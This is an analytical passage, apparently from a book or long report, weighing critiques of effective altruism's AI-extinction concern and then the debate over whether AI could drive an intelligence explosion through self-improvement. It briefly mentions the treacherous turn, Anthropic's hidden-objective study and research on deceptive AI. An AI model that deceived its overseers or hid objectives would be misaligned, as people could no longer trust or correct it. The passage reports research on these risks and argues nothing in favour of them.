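Narayanan and Kapoor think effective altruists put too much trust in weak evidence. Harsher critics doubt that evidence was ever the main reason for the concern about extinction. They accuse effective altruists of holding a worldview descended from eugenics, of distracting people from the harm AI already does, and of helping to build the companies they fear. Even if true, these charges wouldn't show that AI is safe, but they would give people less reason to rely on effective altruists' estimates of the danger or to trust them to address it.

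### The TESCREAL bundle

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist known for research on algorithmic bias, and Émile Torres traced the pursuit of AGI to eugenics in their 2024 paper *The TESCREAL Bundle*. The acronym stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Extropianism was the first organized transhumanist movement. Cosmists want to settle space and re-engineer the universe. Rationalists, many of whom gathered around Yudkowsky, try to improve how people reason.

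In Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, a published conversation, Gebru and Torres explained that they needed the acronym because the same people kept appearing in several of the ideologies it names. Bostrom, for example, took part in the extropian movement in the 1990s, expected a singularity and helped found longtermism. Torres calls transhumanism the backbone of the bundle and describes singularitarianism as a version of transhumanism that usually centers on the intelligence explosion.

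DAIR, the institute Gebru founded, states the paper's thesis in *The TESCREAL Bundle*: the values behind much of the effort to build AGI come from twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics. The historical link runs through the biologist Julian Huxley, whom a University of Fribourg text calls both an ardent eugenicist and the intellectual father of transhumanism, a word he coined in 1951. Early eugenicists tried to change the population over many generations by controlling who had children, while later transhumanists hoped that genetic engineering and other technologies would let people improve themselves within one generation.

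*The TESCREAL Bundle* (Jaiswal, 2025), a summary of the paper, lists four things that Gebru and Torres think the seven movements share. The movements have common roots and overlapping members. They expect either a technological paradise or an apocalypse. Their members often hold discriminatory attitudes, which show in their preoccupation with IQ and their support for the work of Charles Murray, whom Gebru and Torres consider a scientific racist. The movements have also received tens of billions of dollars from people such as Musk, Thiel, Tallinn and Moskovitz.

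Some of the evidence about attitudes is hard to dismiss. Bostrom's 2002 paper on existential risks lists "dysgenic pressures" among them, meaning the possibility that less intelligent people will have more children, although he thought this would act too slowly to matter. In 2023 he apologized for a 1996 message to an extropian mailing list in which he claimed that Black people were less intelligent than white people and used a racial slur.

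Gebru and Torres don't accuse everyone in these movements of sharing such views. In notes to its guide to the paper, Globaia explains that the claim is about the ideologies driving the race to build AGI, and that many people who work on AI don't know how close they are to those ideologies.

### What the history of an idea can show

An idea can have bad origins and still be true. Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics," also devised statistical regression, and nobody rejects regression for that reason. Bostrom's premises are mostly claims about what machines would do. Whether an AI with a worthless goal would seek resources depends on how the AI works, not on Huxley's opinions. Someone who finds transhumanism repellent may have more reason to fear superintelligence.

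The history is more relevant where the argument depends on values or personal judgment. Bostrom's definition of existential risk includes the loss of "desirable" development, so it matters who decides what is desirable and whom they leave out. His growth model assumes that a single number can represent intelligence, which critics of IQ testing have long disputed. Many estimates of the risk are also little more than personal opinions, and people can reasonably ask how a group's culture shaped them. The history is least relevant to the case that counts only people now alive, because that case needs no view about digital minds or settling space.

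Critics of the acronym also doubt that it names one ideology. Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, compares TESCREAL to liberal democracy, which Republicans and Democrats both take for granted while disagreeing about nearly everything else. Yudkowsky wants to stop AI research, while the investor Marc Andreessen thinks that people who delay AI will be responsible for the deaths it could have prevented. Both assume that AI will transform the future, which may be useful for a stranger to Silicon Valley to know. But a person can worry about AI without wanting to live forever or colonize the galaxy. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024), itself a critical study of how people talk about AGI, warns that skeptics such as Gebru and Torres may treat their target as more uniform than it is.

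Brennan and Torres agree more than their tone suggests, since both accept that much of the practical disagreement comes from different estimates of the probability of disaster. Brennan writes that longtermists' disagreement with Torres is about facts, since anyone who expects AI to cause extinction within 30 years will worry about it. Torres told Truthdig that the bundle's "doomers" and accelerationists share a vision of the future and differ mainly in how likely they think it is that AGI will kill everybody. That probability can't be estimated from the history of eugenics. According to Brennan, Torres also favors a moratorium on AI research, which puts Torres closer to Yudkowsky on policy than to most AI companies.

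The critics' ideas also have earlier sources. *Exploring the anti-TESCREAL ideology*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that Torres and Gebru's attacks on millenarian thinking echo theological debates from the early and middle twentieth century. That is no better a reason to reject their paper than Bostrom's connection to Huxley is to reject his.

The paper's most useful argument doesn't depend on eugenics. In the abstract, which the Center for Genetics and Society reprints, Gebru and Torres state that engineers can evaluate a system with a specific application but cannot properly test an undefined one such as AGI for safety. Engineers can list the conditions in which a braking system must work, but no such list exists for a machine that is supposed to do anything. Bostrom also distrusted safety tests, but because of the treacherous turn. Gebru and Torres conclude that developers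 should build well-defined systems for particular purposes, similar to the tools that Karnofsky proposed in 2012.

### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

Gebru and Torres also think companies use the language of safety to avoid answering for biased products, exploited workers and environmental damage. Many people with no interest in the TESCREAL theory make a similar complaint. *Big bang, low bar*, a 2024 paper on how the public assesses risks, quotes a 2023 *Nature* editorial that told readers to stop discussing "tomorrow's AI doomsday" while AI poses risks today. An essay in *Undark* adds that the people who profit from AI have a motive to warn of a hypothetical threat, because they give up much less by doing so than they would by dealing with present harms and costs.

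The political scientists Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested part of this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 participants: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Participants read five headlines with short introductions about either AI's existential risks, its present harms, such as bias and misinformation, or its benefits. A control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in style would not affect the answers.

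Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how large their impact would be. Headlines about extinction raised ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The table compares ratings of *present* harms by people who saw those headlines with ratings by the control group. The last column gives roughly the chance of seeing a difference at least that large if the headlines had no effect, corrected for the many hypotheses tested.

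| What participants rated about present harms | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them | February | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause them | June | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause them | June | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Their likelihood | May | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Their likelihood | June | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
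| Their impact | May | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Their impact | June | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

If talk of extinction distracted people from present harms, most of these changes should be negative. Only one is, and its p-value is slightly above 0.05, the usual threshold for statistical significance. Hoes and Gilardi ran the June experiment partly to check their earlier results, and the decline did not recur. In June, participants in every group thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

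The experiments measured the opinions of people who had just read five headlines, so they can't show what years of such coverage would do. People can also express concern about every risk on a questionnaire, but legislatures have limited time and foundations have limited budgets. Their concern for one problem can therefore displace another even if nobody's opinion changes. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes was careful to say only that discussion of long-term risks does not *automatically* come at the expense of present ones.

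AlgorithmWatch, a group that studies the social effects of automated systems, points to Open Philanthropy's grants for AI safety as evidence about funding. To show that these grants harmed work on present problems, a critic would have to show that the money would otherwise have funded that work. Open Philanthropy's other main causes were global health, animal welfare and scientific research, so the grants probably took more money from malaria programs than from research on biased algorithms. AI safety may still draw researchers away from present problems, since a computer scientist who studies deceptive AI could have studied discrimination in hiring software.

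The European Union's AI Act shows that one law can address both present harms and the risks of advanced AI. It regulates software that screens job applicants and sets duties for providers of the most powerful general-purpose models. But one law doesn't prove that attention to one problem takes nothing from the other, and nobody has measured how much time legislators would have given to present harms if they had never heard of superintelligence.

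### How OpenAI's founders used the argument

The charge that effective altruists helped to build what they fear is better documented. Elon Musk recommended *Superintelligence* on Twitter in August 2014 and added that AI might be more dangerous than nuclear weapons. Sam Altman's February 2015 blog post *Machine intelligence, part 1* described superhuman machine intelligence as probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and called *Superintelligence* the best thing he had seen on the subject. The people he thanked for reading drafts included Karnofsky, Muehlhauser and Dario Amodei, an AI researcher who later co-founded Anthropic.

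Ten months later Altman, Musk and others announced OpenAI. In an email to Musk that May, later disclosed in their lawsuit, Altman had written that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, so it would be good if someone other than Google did it first. Vinge had predicted this kind of reasoning in 1993. A person who accepts Bostrom's warning and thinks somebody will build the machine regardless can conclude that the responsible thing is to build it first. The documents show that both men took the warning seriously, but not that OpenAI would never have existed without the book, since rivalry with Google was also a motive.

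In 2017, Open Philanthropy granted OpenAI $30 million, and Karnofsky received a seat on OpenAI's board as part of the arrangement. *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026) cites the grant as an example of the movement's part in the AI race. In announcing it, Open Philanthropy disclosed that Amodei, then at OpenAI, was one of its technical advisers and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. OpenAI says donors gave it about $130 million in all, so the grant was nearly a quarter of the total. But Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019, more than thirty times the size of the grant. Open Philanthropy's money probably mattered most in the early years, and became a minor part of OpenAI's finances soon afterwards.

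The grant was meant to secure influence over safety at OpenAI, but that influence did not last. In November 2023 the company's board, which included two members with ties to effective altruism, dismissed Altman. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, Altman returned within five days, and both members lost their seats.

### Anthropic and the question of dependence

Dario and Daniela Amodei left OpenAI with several colleagues and founded Anthropic in 2021. Tallinn led its first funding round, which raised $124 million and included an investment from Moskovitz. Bankman-Fried's companies supplied about $500 million of the second round. Tallinn has described his policy as, roughly, investing in AI and spending the proceeds on AI safety. Gebru told Truthdig that this flow of money was why she could no longer ignore effective altruists, who had once been a fringe group in her field.

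Some of the movement's leading figures have since gone to work at Anthropic. Karnofsky joined in 2025 and is married to Daniela Amodei, its president, who owns a significant stake in the company. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith announced that he was leaving Open Philanthropy after almost seven years and would help design the character of Claude, Anthropic's AI.

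Whether Anthropic counts as part of the movement depends partly on definitions. Torres (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*, calls the company "basically an EA organization" and describes Dario Amodei as one of the very first effective altruists. Scribner reports that *Time* found deep ties to the movement among early staff and funders, but that neither Dario nor Daniela Amodei has identified as an effective altruist.

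Anthropic's planned public offering would make the connection much more valuable. TMTPost's *AI安全背后的哲学思想，有效利他主义如何影响硅谷？* reported in November 2026 that the company had recently filed a prospectus. Many employees hold shares, as do the founders, who have pledged most of their wealth to charity. Torres expects billions of dollars to reach the movement. One billion dollars a year would be twenty times what Open Philanthropy spent on AI safety in 2024.

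Williams (2026) concludes in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* that the movement has grown too close to AI companies and that humanists should take the lead instead. He also thinks the movement is too willing to hand the future to AI. Suppose that an organization that evaluates AI companies spends $20 million a year and gets $12 million of it from Anthropic's staff. If it supports a law that halves the value of their shares, and they halve their gifts, it loses 30 percent of its budget. Expecting that loss gives its directors a reason not to support the law, even if nobody threatens them.

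People inside the movement have argued about this too. One reader of *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* commented that money is no use to anyone if the world ends, so shares in an AI company shouldn't corrupt a person who understands the risk. Another replied that it will rarely be obvious whether a particular decision puts survival at stake, and that honorable people tend to rationalize when the facts are unclear. The second argument is better, because almost every decision about AI safety involves a guess about a small change in probability, and a financial interest can bias that guess without the person noticing. Crary (2026) likewise argues in *Doing good in an age of big tech and declining democracy* that even honest attempts at philanthropy can go wrong in ways that resemble reputation laundering.

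But the movement hasn't simply adopted the industry's position. *Influence from within on AI doesn't work so bye bye*, a bitter farewell on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls people who hoped to improve OpenAI and Anthropic from inside fools. One reader answered that he had given $30,000 to PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt, and another cited a survey in which only 5 percent of the forum's users wanted to accelerate AI. These views come from people who chose to respond, and most of the new money hasn't arrived yet, so they don't show what the movement's organizations will do once they depend on that money.

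### Whether careful developers make things better

Anthropic defends its existence as a bet that, if powerful AI is coming anyway, it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier than to leave it to others. On this argument, such a company can study the most advanced systems directly, show competitors that a safety method works without ruining the product, and tell governments what is feasible. Anthropic's experiment with the hidden objective is an example of such direct study.

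However, another strong competitor makes everyone hurry. Suppose the risk of catastrophe would be 10 percent if a careful company stayed out. By joining, the company brings dangerous AI forward by a year, so everyone loses a year of research that would have removed a fifth of the risk. The risk rises to 12.5 percent. If the company's own methods then remove a fifth, the risk returns to 10 percent, so joining has not reduced it. If the company had brought dangerous AI forward by only six months, the risk would end up at about 8.9 percent.

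Nobody knows the real values. The defense is strongest for someone who joins an existing company, since one more safety researcher probably speeds it up only a little. It is weaker for the people who founded or financed a new competitor, and weakest if others could have been persuaded to wait. But by the time Anthropic first raised money, investors were interested enough in AI that the company could probably have found a few hundred million dollars without Tallinn and Moskovitz. Their investments may have affected who owned the company more than whether it grew.

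### The political attack of September 2026

In the summer and autumn of 2026, people in the AI industry began asking governments to slow it down. In July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter that asked the US government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In September, Dario Amodei called for a slowdown, and Altman, Hassabis and Musk backed him. The same month, a researcher named Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a public warning, which more than 100 million people read within a day.

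President Trump rejected the idea at once, saying that he was the only "guardrail" AI needed, according to The Irish Times' *Trump says attempts to limit artificial intelligence are part of ‘sick conspiracy’* (2026). Scribner reports that he told Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, that the robots would not be taking over and that "the whole thing is a hoax." The Defense Department posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism," and Emil Michael, one of its under secretaries, traced the push for AI safety to a "pretty dystopian" ideology. Gold's *Behind the Trump administration’s pro-AI meme campaign* (2026) describes an organized effort to cast effective altruists as the enemy. A week later, Curi and Caputo's *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* (2026) reported that the president's allies were turning Amodei into the face of "doomerism."

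The most developed version of the case came from Shyam Sankar, the chief technology officer of Palantir, which sells AI software to the American military. *The Dangerous Ideology Behind the AI Warnings* (Sankar, 2026) compares effective altruists to Lenin's vanguard, a small group that claims special insight into the future and a right to make others comply. Sankar thinks they want to restrict ordinary Americans' access to the most important technology of the century. His point about accountability deserves an answer, because a few donors and researchers do have unusual influence over AI policy and no voter chose them, though this is also true of the executives who decide how fast to build AI.

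Ben Goertzel (2026), in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, argues that Coxon had feared AGI long before he worked at Anthropic, and that a network of effective altruists helped him publicize his exit. Goertzel is the leading cosmist in Gebru and Torres's bundle, so his attack on effective altruists is further evidence that the bundle doesn't act as one movement.

These critics and Torres can't all be right about whose interests the concern serves. Torres thinks effective altruism drives the race to build AGI, while Sankar and the administration think it will make America lose that race. There is some evidence for each view, since effective altruists have financed both AI companies and campaigns to restrain them. The administration also has interests of its own. *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) reports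 that the administration fears losing ground to China and a stock market fall if AI development slows. An argument from motives therefore counts as much against those who call the danger a hoax as against those who warn of it.

The label also fits the worried public poorly. Forlini cites a *Politico* poll in which 63 percent of Americans thought AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity, far more people than belong to the effective altruism movement. Not all effective altruists expect disaster. Olvera (2026), in *Effective Altruism is about asking questions*, writes that many members who work on AI safety don't think AI will kill everyone, and complains that a loud minority has come to represent a movement that, by GiveWell's estimate, has saved about 340,000 lives.

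### Pacing and regulatory capture

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei proposes a law that would require the leading AI companies to assess risks, accept outside testing and admit evaluators to their offices, and that would let the government block risky training. A company with a much stronger new model would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. If such models would otherwise arrive every six months, a 90-day wait would stretch four generations from two years to three. Amodei opposes a general pause. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (November 2026) reports a separate proposal by Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman. Companies would agree on successive limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one.

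David Sacks, a Trump adviser who had already spoken of a "Doomer Industrial Complex," called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture," according to *AI leaders beg* (Axios, December 2026). The term means that companies turn rules meant to restrain them into rules that protect them, usually from competitors. The suspicion is reasonable, because if testing and paperwork cost $20 million a year, they would take 0.04 percent of revenue at a company with $50 billion in revenue, but 20 percent at one with $100 million.

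Several features of the plan don't fit the accusation well. It applies only to companies at the frontier, so a small firm would be exempt until it had nearly caught up. The waiting period and the government's power to block training would restrict Anthropic's most valuable activity, which also counts against the Undark essay's explanation of extinction warnings as an easy substitute for sacrifice. But the details could still favor the leading companies. A wait that applied equally to everyone would preserve their lead, and a company that helps define "risky" training will know best how to keep its own training outside the definition.

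The outside evaluators are the plan's weakest point. If many of them rely on donations from people who own shares in Anthropic, the company's critics will have good reason to doubt a favorable report, even an honest one. Some effective altruists have suggested that the most sensitive organizations refuse large gifts from people with a stake in AI, or that other donors guarantee those organizations' budgets for several years. A government could also pay for the evaluations with a levy on every frontier AI company and choose the evaluators itself.

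## Whether AI could speed up its own improvement fast enough

Good did not show whether each round of self-improvement would bring larger or smaller gains than the one before. Bostrom expected a rapid takeoff because he thought recalcitrance, the effort needed for each further unit of machine intelligence, would fall. Thorstad made the most detailed case against such a takeoff in *Against the singularity hypothesis*. He accepts for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence, and disputes only the explosive growth that Bostrom and others expect to follow.

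### A forecast of infinite population

In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a curve to estimates of the world's population over about two thousand years. The percentage growth rate had risen as the population grew. Their curve, a hyperbola, reaches infinity on a definite date, which they calculated as Friday, 13 November 2026.

Their formula worked well for decades. It gives 3.6 billion people for 1975, when there were about 4 billion, and 6.9 billion for 2000, when there were about 6.1 billion. But for 2020 it gives 27 billion, more than three times the true number. About 8.3 billion people were alive when the day came.

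Thorstad uses a population forecast to show that growth can accelerate for a long time and then stop. World population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, but the United Nations projected in 2019 that it would level off at around 11 billion by 2100. An intelligence explosion would have to go much further, to at least 100 to 1,000 times the human level according to Goertzel and a co-author, whom Thorstad cites. Rapid progress in AI today is therefore weak evidence that the same growth would continue to superintelligence.

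### Five objections to explosive growth

Thorstad's first objection is about the burden of proof. Even if intelligence doubled every two years, a thousandfold rise would take 20 years, while in Bostrom's example it takes less than 18 months. Thorstad thinks such an unusual claim needs many excellent reasons. In his 2022 working paper, he recommended "very low" confidence in it until someone supplies them, but he softened this to "low" in the published version.

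Accelerating growth is less unusual than this suggests, however. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) cites the economist Michael Kremer's finding that over the past million years, the population's growth rate was roughly proportional to its size. Von Foerster extrapolated the same pattern, so it is a precedent for accelerating growth but also a warning that such growth ends. The burden of proof also depends on the claim. If AI made research ten times as fast, with no further acceleration, each year would bring a decade's worth of progress. Ord considers even that dangerous, and it requires much less evidence than an explosion does.

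Thorstad also argues that good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond where the most easily fooled fish are caught first. American regulators approved more than forty new drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s, after adjusting for inflation, but fewer than one in the 2000s. Rich countries raised their spending on agricultural research by over 60 percent between 1971 and 1991, while growth in crop yields fell by 15 percent. AI researchers would face the same shortage of easy ideas as human ones, although Thorstad grants that they would be better at keeping track of a large body of knowledge.

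The usual reply is that the number of researchers would also grow. Unlike a new drug, which doesn't discover other drugs, a more efficient AI program lets the same computers run more AI researchers. Progress speeds up if this extra labor more than makes up for the growing difficulty of research, and slows down if it doesn't. The objection is correct about the difficulty, but we can't tell whether progress would speed up without figures for both the difficulty and the extra labor.

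A third problem is bottlenecks. If a computer could do nine-tenths of a task instantly but could not speed up the rest, the whole task would go only ten times as fast. Better hardware requires mines, factories and power plants, and Thorstad doubts that anyone could make all of these thousands of times more efficient overnight. In a simulation in Luuk (2026), *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, intelligence helps an agent choose which hypothesis to test but does not shorten the test. When each test took 100 times as long, even an agent that always chose the best available hypothesis needed 902 units of time instead of 9.4.

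Bottlenecks limit the speed of progress, but the limit may be high. If they capped the acceleration at tenfold, thirty years of research would still fit into three. Luuk accepts that bottlenecks are weaker in purely digital work, where tests can be quick. Much AI research is purely digital, although training a large model can take months.

Fourth, growth eventually meets physical limits. The transistors in the best chips are only about ten times as wide as an atom, and packing more of them together creates heat that is difficult to remove. New chip factories cost billions of dollars. Ord agrees that there must be a ceiling, and says it might be set by things such as the available energy, the design of silicon chips or the supply of training data. But nobody knows how high it is. If it is a million times above the human level, growth could be explosive for most of the way there. Thorstad's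 best evidence is also about chips, and AI could improve its software without smaller transistors.

Thorstad's last objection is that performance grows much more slowly than computing power. The largest number of transistors on a chip rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. He cites a study in which Neil Thompson and colleagues examined chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil exploration. In each field, computing power grew exponentially, but performance improved only at a roughly constant rate.

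Ord replies that the size of the steps depends on the scale. Chess ratings use the Elo system, in which every additional 400 points multiplies a player's odds against a given opponent by ten. A program that gains 50 points a year improves linearly in Elo, but its odds grow exponentially, by a factor of ten every eight years. Neither scale is obviously the right measure of intelligence. Ord's reply answers Thorstad on chess and Go, but not on weather forecasts, which don't use Elo ratings. For an intelligence explosion, the most relevant measure is how much useful AI research a system can do, and researchers had barely begun to measure that when Thorstad wrote.

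### Whether Bostrom misread Moore's law

Bostrom assumed that a system's intelligence doubles every 18 months if human effort stays constant. He based this partly on Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years.

Thorstad thinks this misreads the record. Hardware doubled that fast, but intelligence did not, and the effort was not constant, as Bostrom conceded. Each doubling of hardware in 2014 took about 18 times as much research as in 1971. Thorstad concludes that recalcitrance has been rising, in which case Bostrom's formula would not even give exponential growth.

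The point about effort weakens the argument less than Thorstad believes, because Bostrom defined recalcitrance as the effort per *unit* of improvement, and each doubling adds twice as many units as the one before. From 1971 to 2014, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21.5 times, increasing roughly three millionfold. The effort per doubling rose 18-fold, so the effort per additional transistor fell by a factor of about 165,000. For hardware, recalcitrance in Bostrom's sense fell almost as fast as he assumed.

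The same figures imply that each doubling took only about 14 percent more research than the previous one. If the chips had done the research themselves, and twice the capacity had meant twice the research, progress would have accelerated sharply, because each doubling would have doubled the rate of research while the amount needed rose by only about 14 percent.

Thorstad's other point is more important because it challenges the assumption that better hardware means proportionately more research. A company with twice the computing power can run twice as many copies of an AI researcher, even if no copy becomes more intelligent. But those copies couldn't use a better chip until someone built a factory to make it. Recent work has therefore concentrated on a "software intelligence explosion," in which AI systems improve AI software while the supply of chips stays the same.

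### A model of the feedback

Economists have a standard equation for how fast ideas accumulate, which several recent papers apply to AI software:

dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β)

- **A** is the efficiency of the software, meaning how much research a given amount of computing power can do.
- **t** is time, so dA/dt is the rate at which efficiency improves.
- **L** is the amount of research labor.
- **δ** (delta) is a constant for how productive that labor is.
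- **λ** (lambda) shows how well extra researchers add to one another's work. It is 1 if twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast, and less than 1 if they duplicate or obstruct one another.
- **β** (beta) shows how quickly ideas become harder to find. A higher value means that each advance makes the next one more difficult.

Suppose that AI does all the research. The amount of labor is then the computing power, C, multiplied by the efficiency of the software, so L = CA. Substituting this into the equation gives

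dA/dt = δC^λ A^(1+λ−β).

If C stays the same, δC^λ is a constant, k, and the equation becomes

dA/dt = kA^r, where r = 1 + λ − β.

The result depends on whether r is above or below 1, or equivalently, whether λ is larger or smaller than β. If λ = 0.7 and β = 0.5, then r = 1.2. Each time efficiency doubles, the doubled labor makes progress 2^0.7, or 1.62, times as fast, while the greater difficulty divides the percentage growth rate by 2^0.5, or 1.41, so the growth rate rises by about 15 percent. With the two values swapped, r is 0.8 and the growth rate falls by about 13 percent with each doubling.

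With k = 1 per year and A = 1 at the start, the solution is A = 1/(1 − 0.2t)⁵ for r = 1.2 and A = (1 + 0.2t)⁵ for r = 0.8. The table also includes r = 1, which gives exponential growth.

| Years | A if r = 0.8 | A if r = 1 | A if r = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2.5 | 2.7 | 3.1 |
| 2 | 5.4 | 7.4 | 12.9 |
| 3 | 10.5 | 20 | 98 |
| 4 | 19 | 55 | 3,125 |
| 5 | 32 | 148 | Unbounded |

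After four years, the software in the right-hand column is 165 times as efficient as the software in the left. After one year the difference is only about 20 percent, which a rough measurement could easily miss, so an observer might not be able to tell an explosion from steady progress until it was well under way.

Bostrom's example is an extreme case of the same model. Once the system does nearly all the work of improving itself, his equation is close to dI/dt = kI², so r is 2. In the model, though, A measures the software's efficiency rather than its intelligence, which supports a more cautious conclusion than his example does. A high value of A would mean a huge number of AI researchers at work, who might or might not find out how to build something much cleverer than themselves.

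### Ord on growth without a singularity

In the model above, any growth faster than exponential reaches infinity at a definite time, which makes it a singularity in the mathematical sense. Ord's paper, published in August 2026, shows that the connection comes from the choice of equation. If the rate of improvement is some other function of efficiency, f(A), the time needed to reach infinity from a starting level A₀ is

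∫ dA/f(A), taken from A₀ to infinity.

The process has a singularity only if this total is finite, and for dA/dt = A log A it is infinite. The solution, A = A₀^(e^t), eventually overtakes every exponential curve but is finite at every time. Starting from 2, it reaches about 7 after one unit of time, 168 after two and 1.1 million after three. Growth might follow this equation if A were the number of AI researchers and each became slightly more productive as their number grew. Kurzweil preferred the same form because he did not see how a finite world could produce infinite knowledge.

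Ord thinks the length of each round of improvement matters more than the exact equation. He uses "generation time" for the time a company takes to design a new model with help from its current one and then train it. If the generation time is always six months, only a finite number of rounds can take place before any given date, and each adds a finite amount, so there can be no singularity. But growth can still be enormous. A system that starts at 2 and squares its capability every six months reaches 4.3 billion after two and a half years.

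A singularity requires infinitely many rounds of improvement in a finite time, so the time per round must shrink toward zero fast enough. Rounds of a year, half a year, a quarter of a year and so on all fit into two years. But if they take a year, half a year, a third of a year, a quarter of a year and so on, their total length has no limit. If the rounds shrink fast enough, adding one unit of capability in each is sufficient for a singularity.

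This makes the classic stories of runaway growth look much less plausible. On the schedule in Yudkowsky's 1996 essay, the tenth doubling of computer speed would take about a day and a half, and the twentieth about two minutes, which is too short to design, manufacture and install a new generation of chips.

Some rounds of improvement are much shorter than others. Ord estimates that new chipmaking technology takes decades, and better methods for a model's main training take months. A program can rewrite the instructions and tools around a model in seconds, but he expects the gains from that to run out quickly if the model itself doesn't change. He therefore thinks that in an explosion, progress would probably accelerate while AI replaced slow human work, then continue at a fast but steady exponential rate once the rounds could get no shorter, and finally level off.

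Ord's result rules out the unlimited growth at the end of Bostrom's example, but not a takeoff that lasts months or a few years. If the shortest possible round is a month and each round doubles a system's capability, a thousandfold gain takes ten months.

### Estimates of r

In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson used past progress in AI software to estimate whether the feedback would be strong enough, and concluded that such an explosion is plausible. Papers of this kind usually define r as λ/β, the number of times efficiency doubles when research effort doubles. This ratio differs in value from 1 + λ − β, but both are above 1 exactly when λ is larger than β.

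In Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Davidson and Tom Houlden took 1.2 as a central value for this ratio, within a range of 0.4 to 3.6. They then simulated what would follow if AI took over all AI research. They estimated about a 60 percent chance that better software alone would fit more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20 percent chance that it would fit in more than ten.

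The two papers are not independent evidence, since both draw heavily on estimates that Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues published in 2024, as *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* acknowledges. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* gives later estimates for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. Much of the probability lies above the threshold of 1, but the uncertainty is very large and the estimates fall on both sides. The data are also poor, since researchers have only imperfect measures of how much work went into past improvements and how much those improvements achieved.

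Better data on the past might still not settle the question. Ord points out that whether growth explodes depends on what happens at every later level of capability. An r above 1 today is some evidence of an explosion, but r could fall as the easier ideas run out, or rise if more capable systems found better ways of doing research.

### Whether computing power would hold research back

The basic model holds computing power constant and assumes that more AI researchers can still make progress. But AI researchers need chips to run experiments. If ten times as many researchers share the same chips, most may spend their time waiting.

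In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to study whether labor and computing power can replace each other in AI research. Two versions of their analysis gave opposite answers. In the basic version, labor and computing power can replace each other, so a large supply of AI researchers could make up for a shortage of chips. In the second, which accounts for the growing size of the most advanced models, labor and computing power are each of little use without the other.

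The difference depends on how much researchers can learn from small experiments. If a method that works on a small model usually works on a large one, the same chips can run many useful tests. If researchers have to test their ideas on models close to the largest size, each test takes more computing power as models grow. Data from four companies over ten years is too limited to show which is the case.

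Researchers can also get more out of the same chips by choosing better experiments. If one scientist needs ten experiments to find an improvement and another needs five, the second in effect has twice as much computing power. This skill could ease the bottleneck, and researchers began to measure it directly in 2026.

### How well AI chooses experiments

In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested how well AI models design experiments and draw the right conclusions from them, an ability they call experimental research taste. They wrote eight new AI research tasks, such as selecting training data or making a model resist hostile prompts, and kept the details secret so that no model could have seen them in training. The tested model could only describe experiments and read the reports. A second AI, the same in every run, wrote the code and ran the experiments, so the results did not depend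 on the tested model's programming skill.

Each run could use a single Nvidia H100 chip for up to 40 hours and could last up to 120 hours in total. At least two of 24 human experts attempted each task under the same conditions, and Jaffe and Sherburn used the best attempt as the standard. They then ran 20 models, usually six times per task. If the expert needed 40 hours of chip time to reach a score that a model reached in 20, the model had a "compute multiplier" of 2.

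The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. An average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert. The multiplier of the leading models doubled about every 14 months before December 2025 and has doubled about every three months since. This partly meets Thorstad's demand for a measure on which AI improves exponentially, and the measure is directly connected to AI research.

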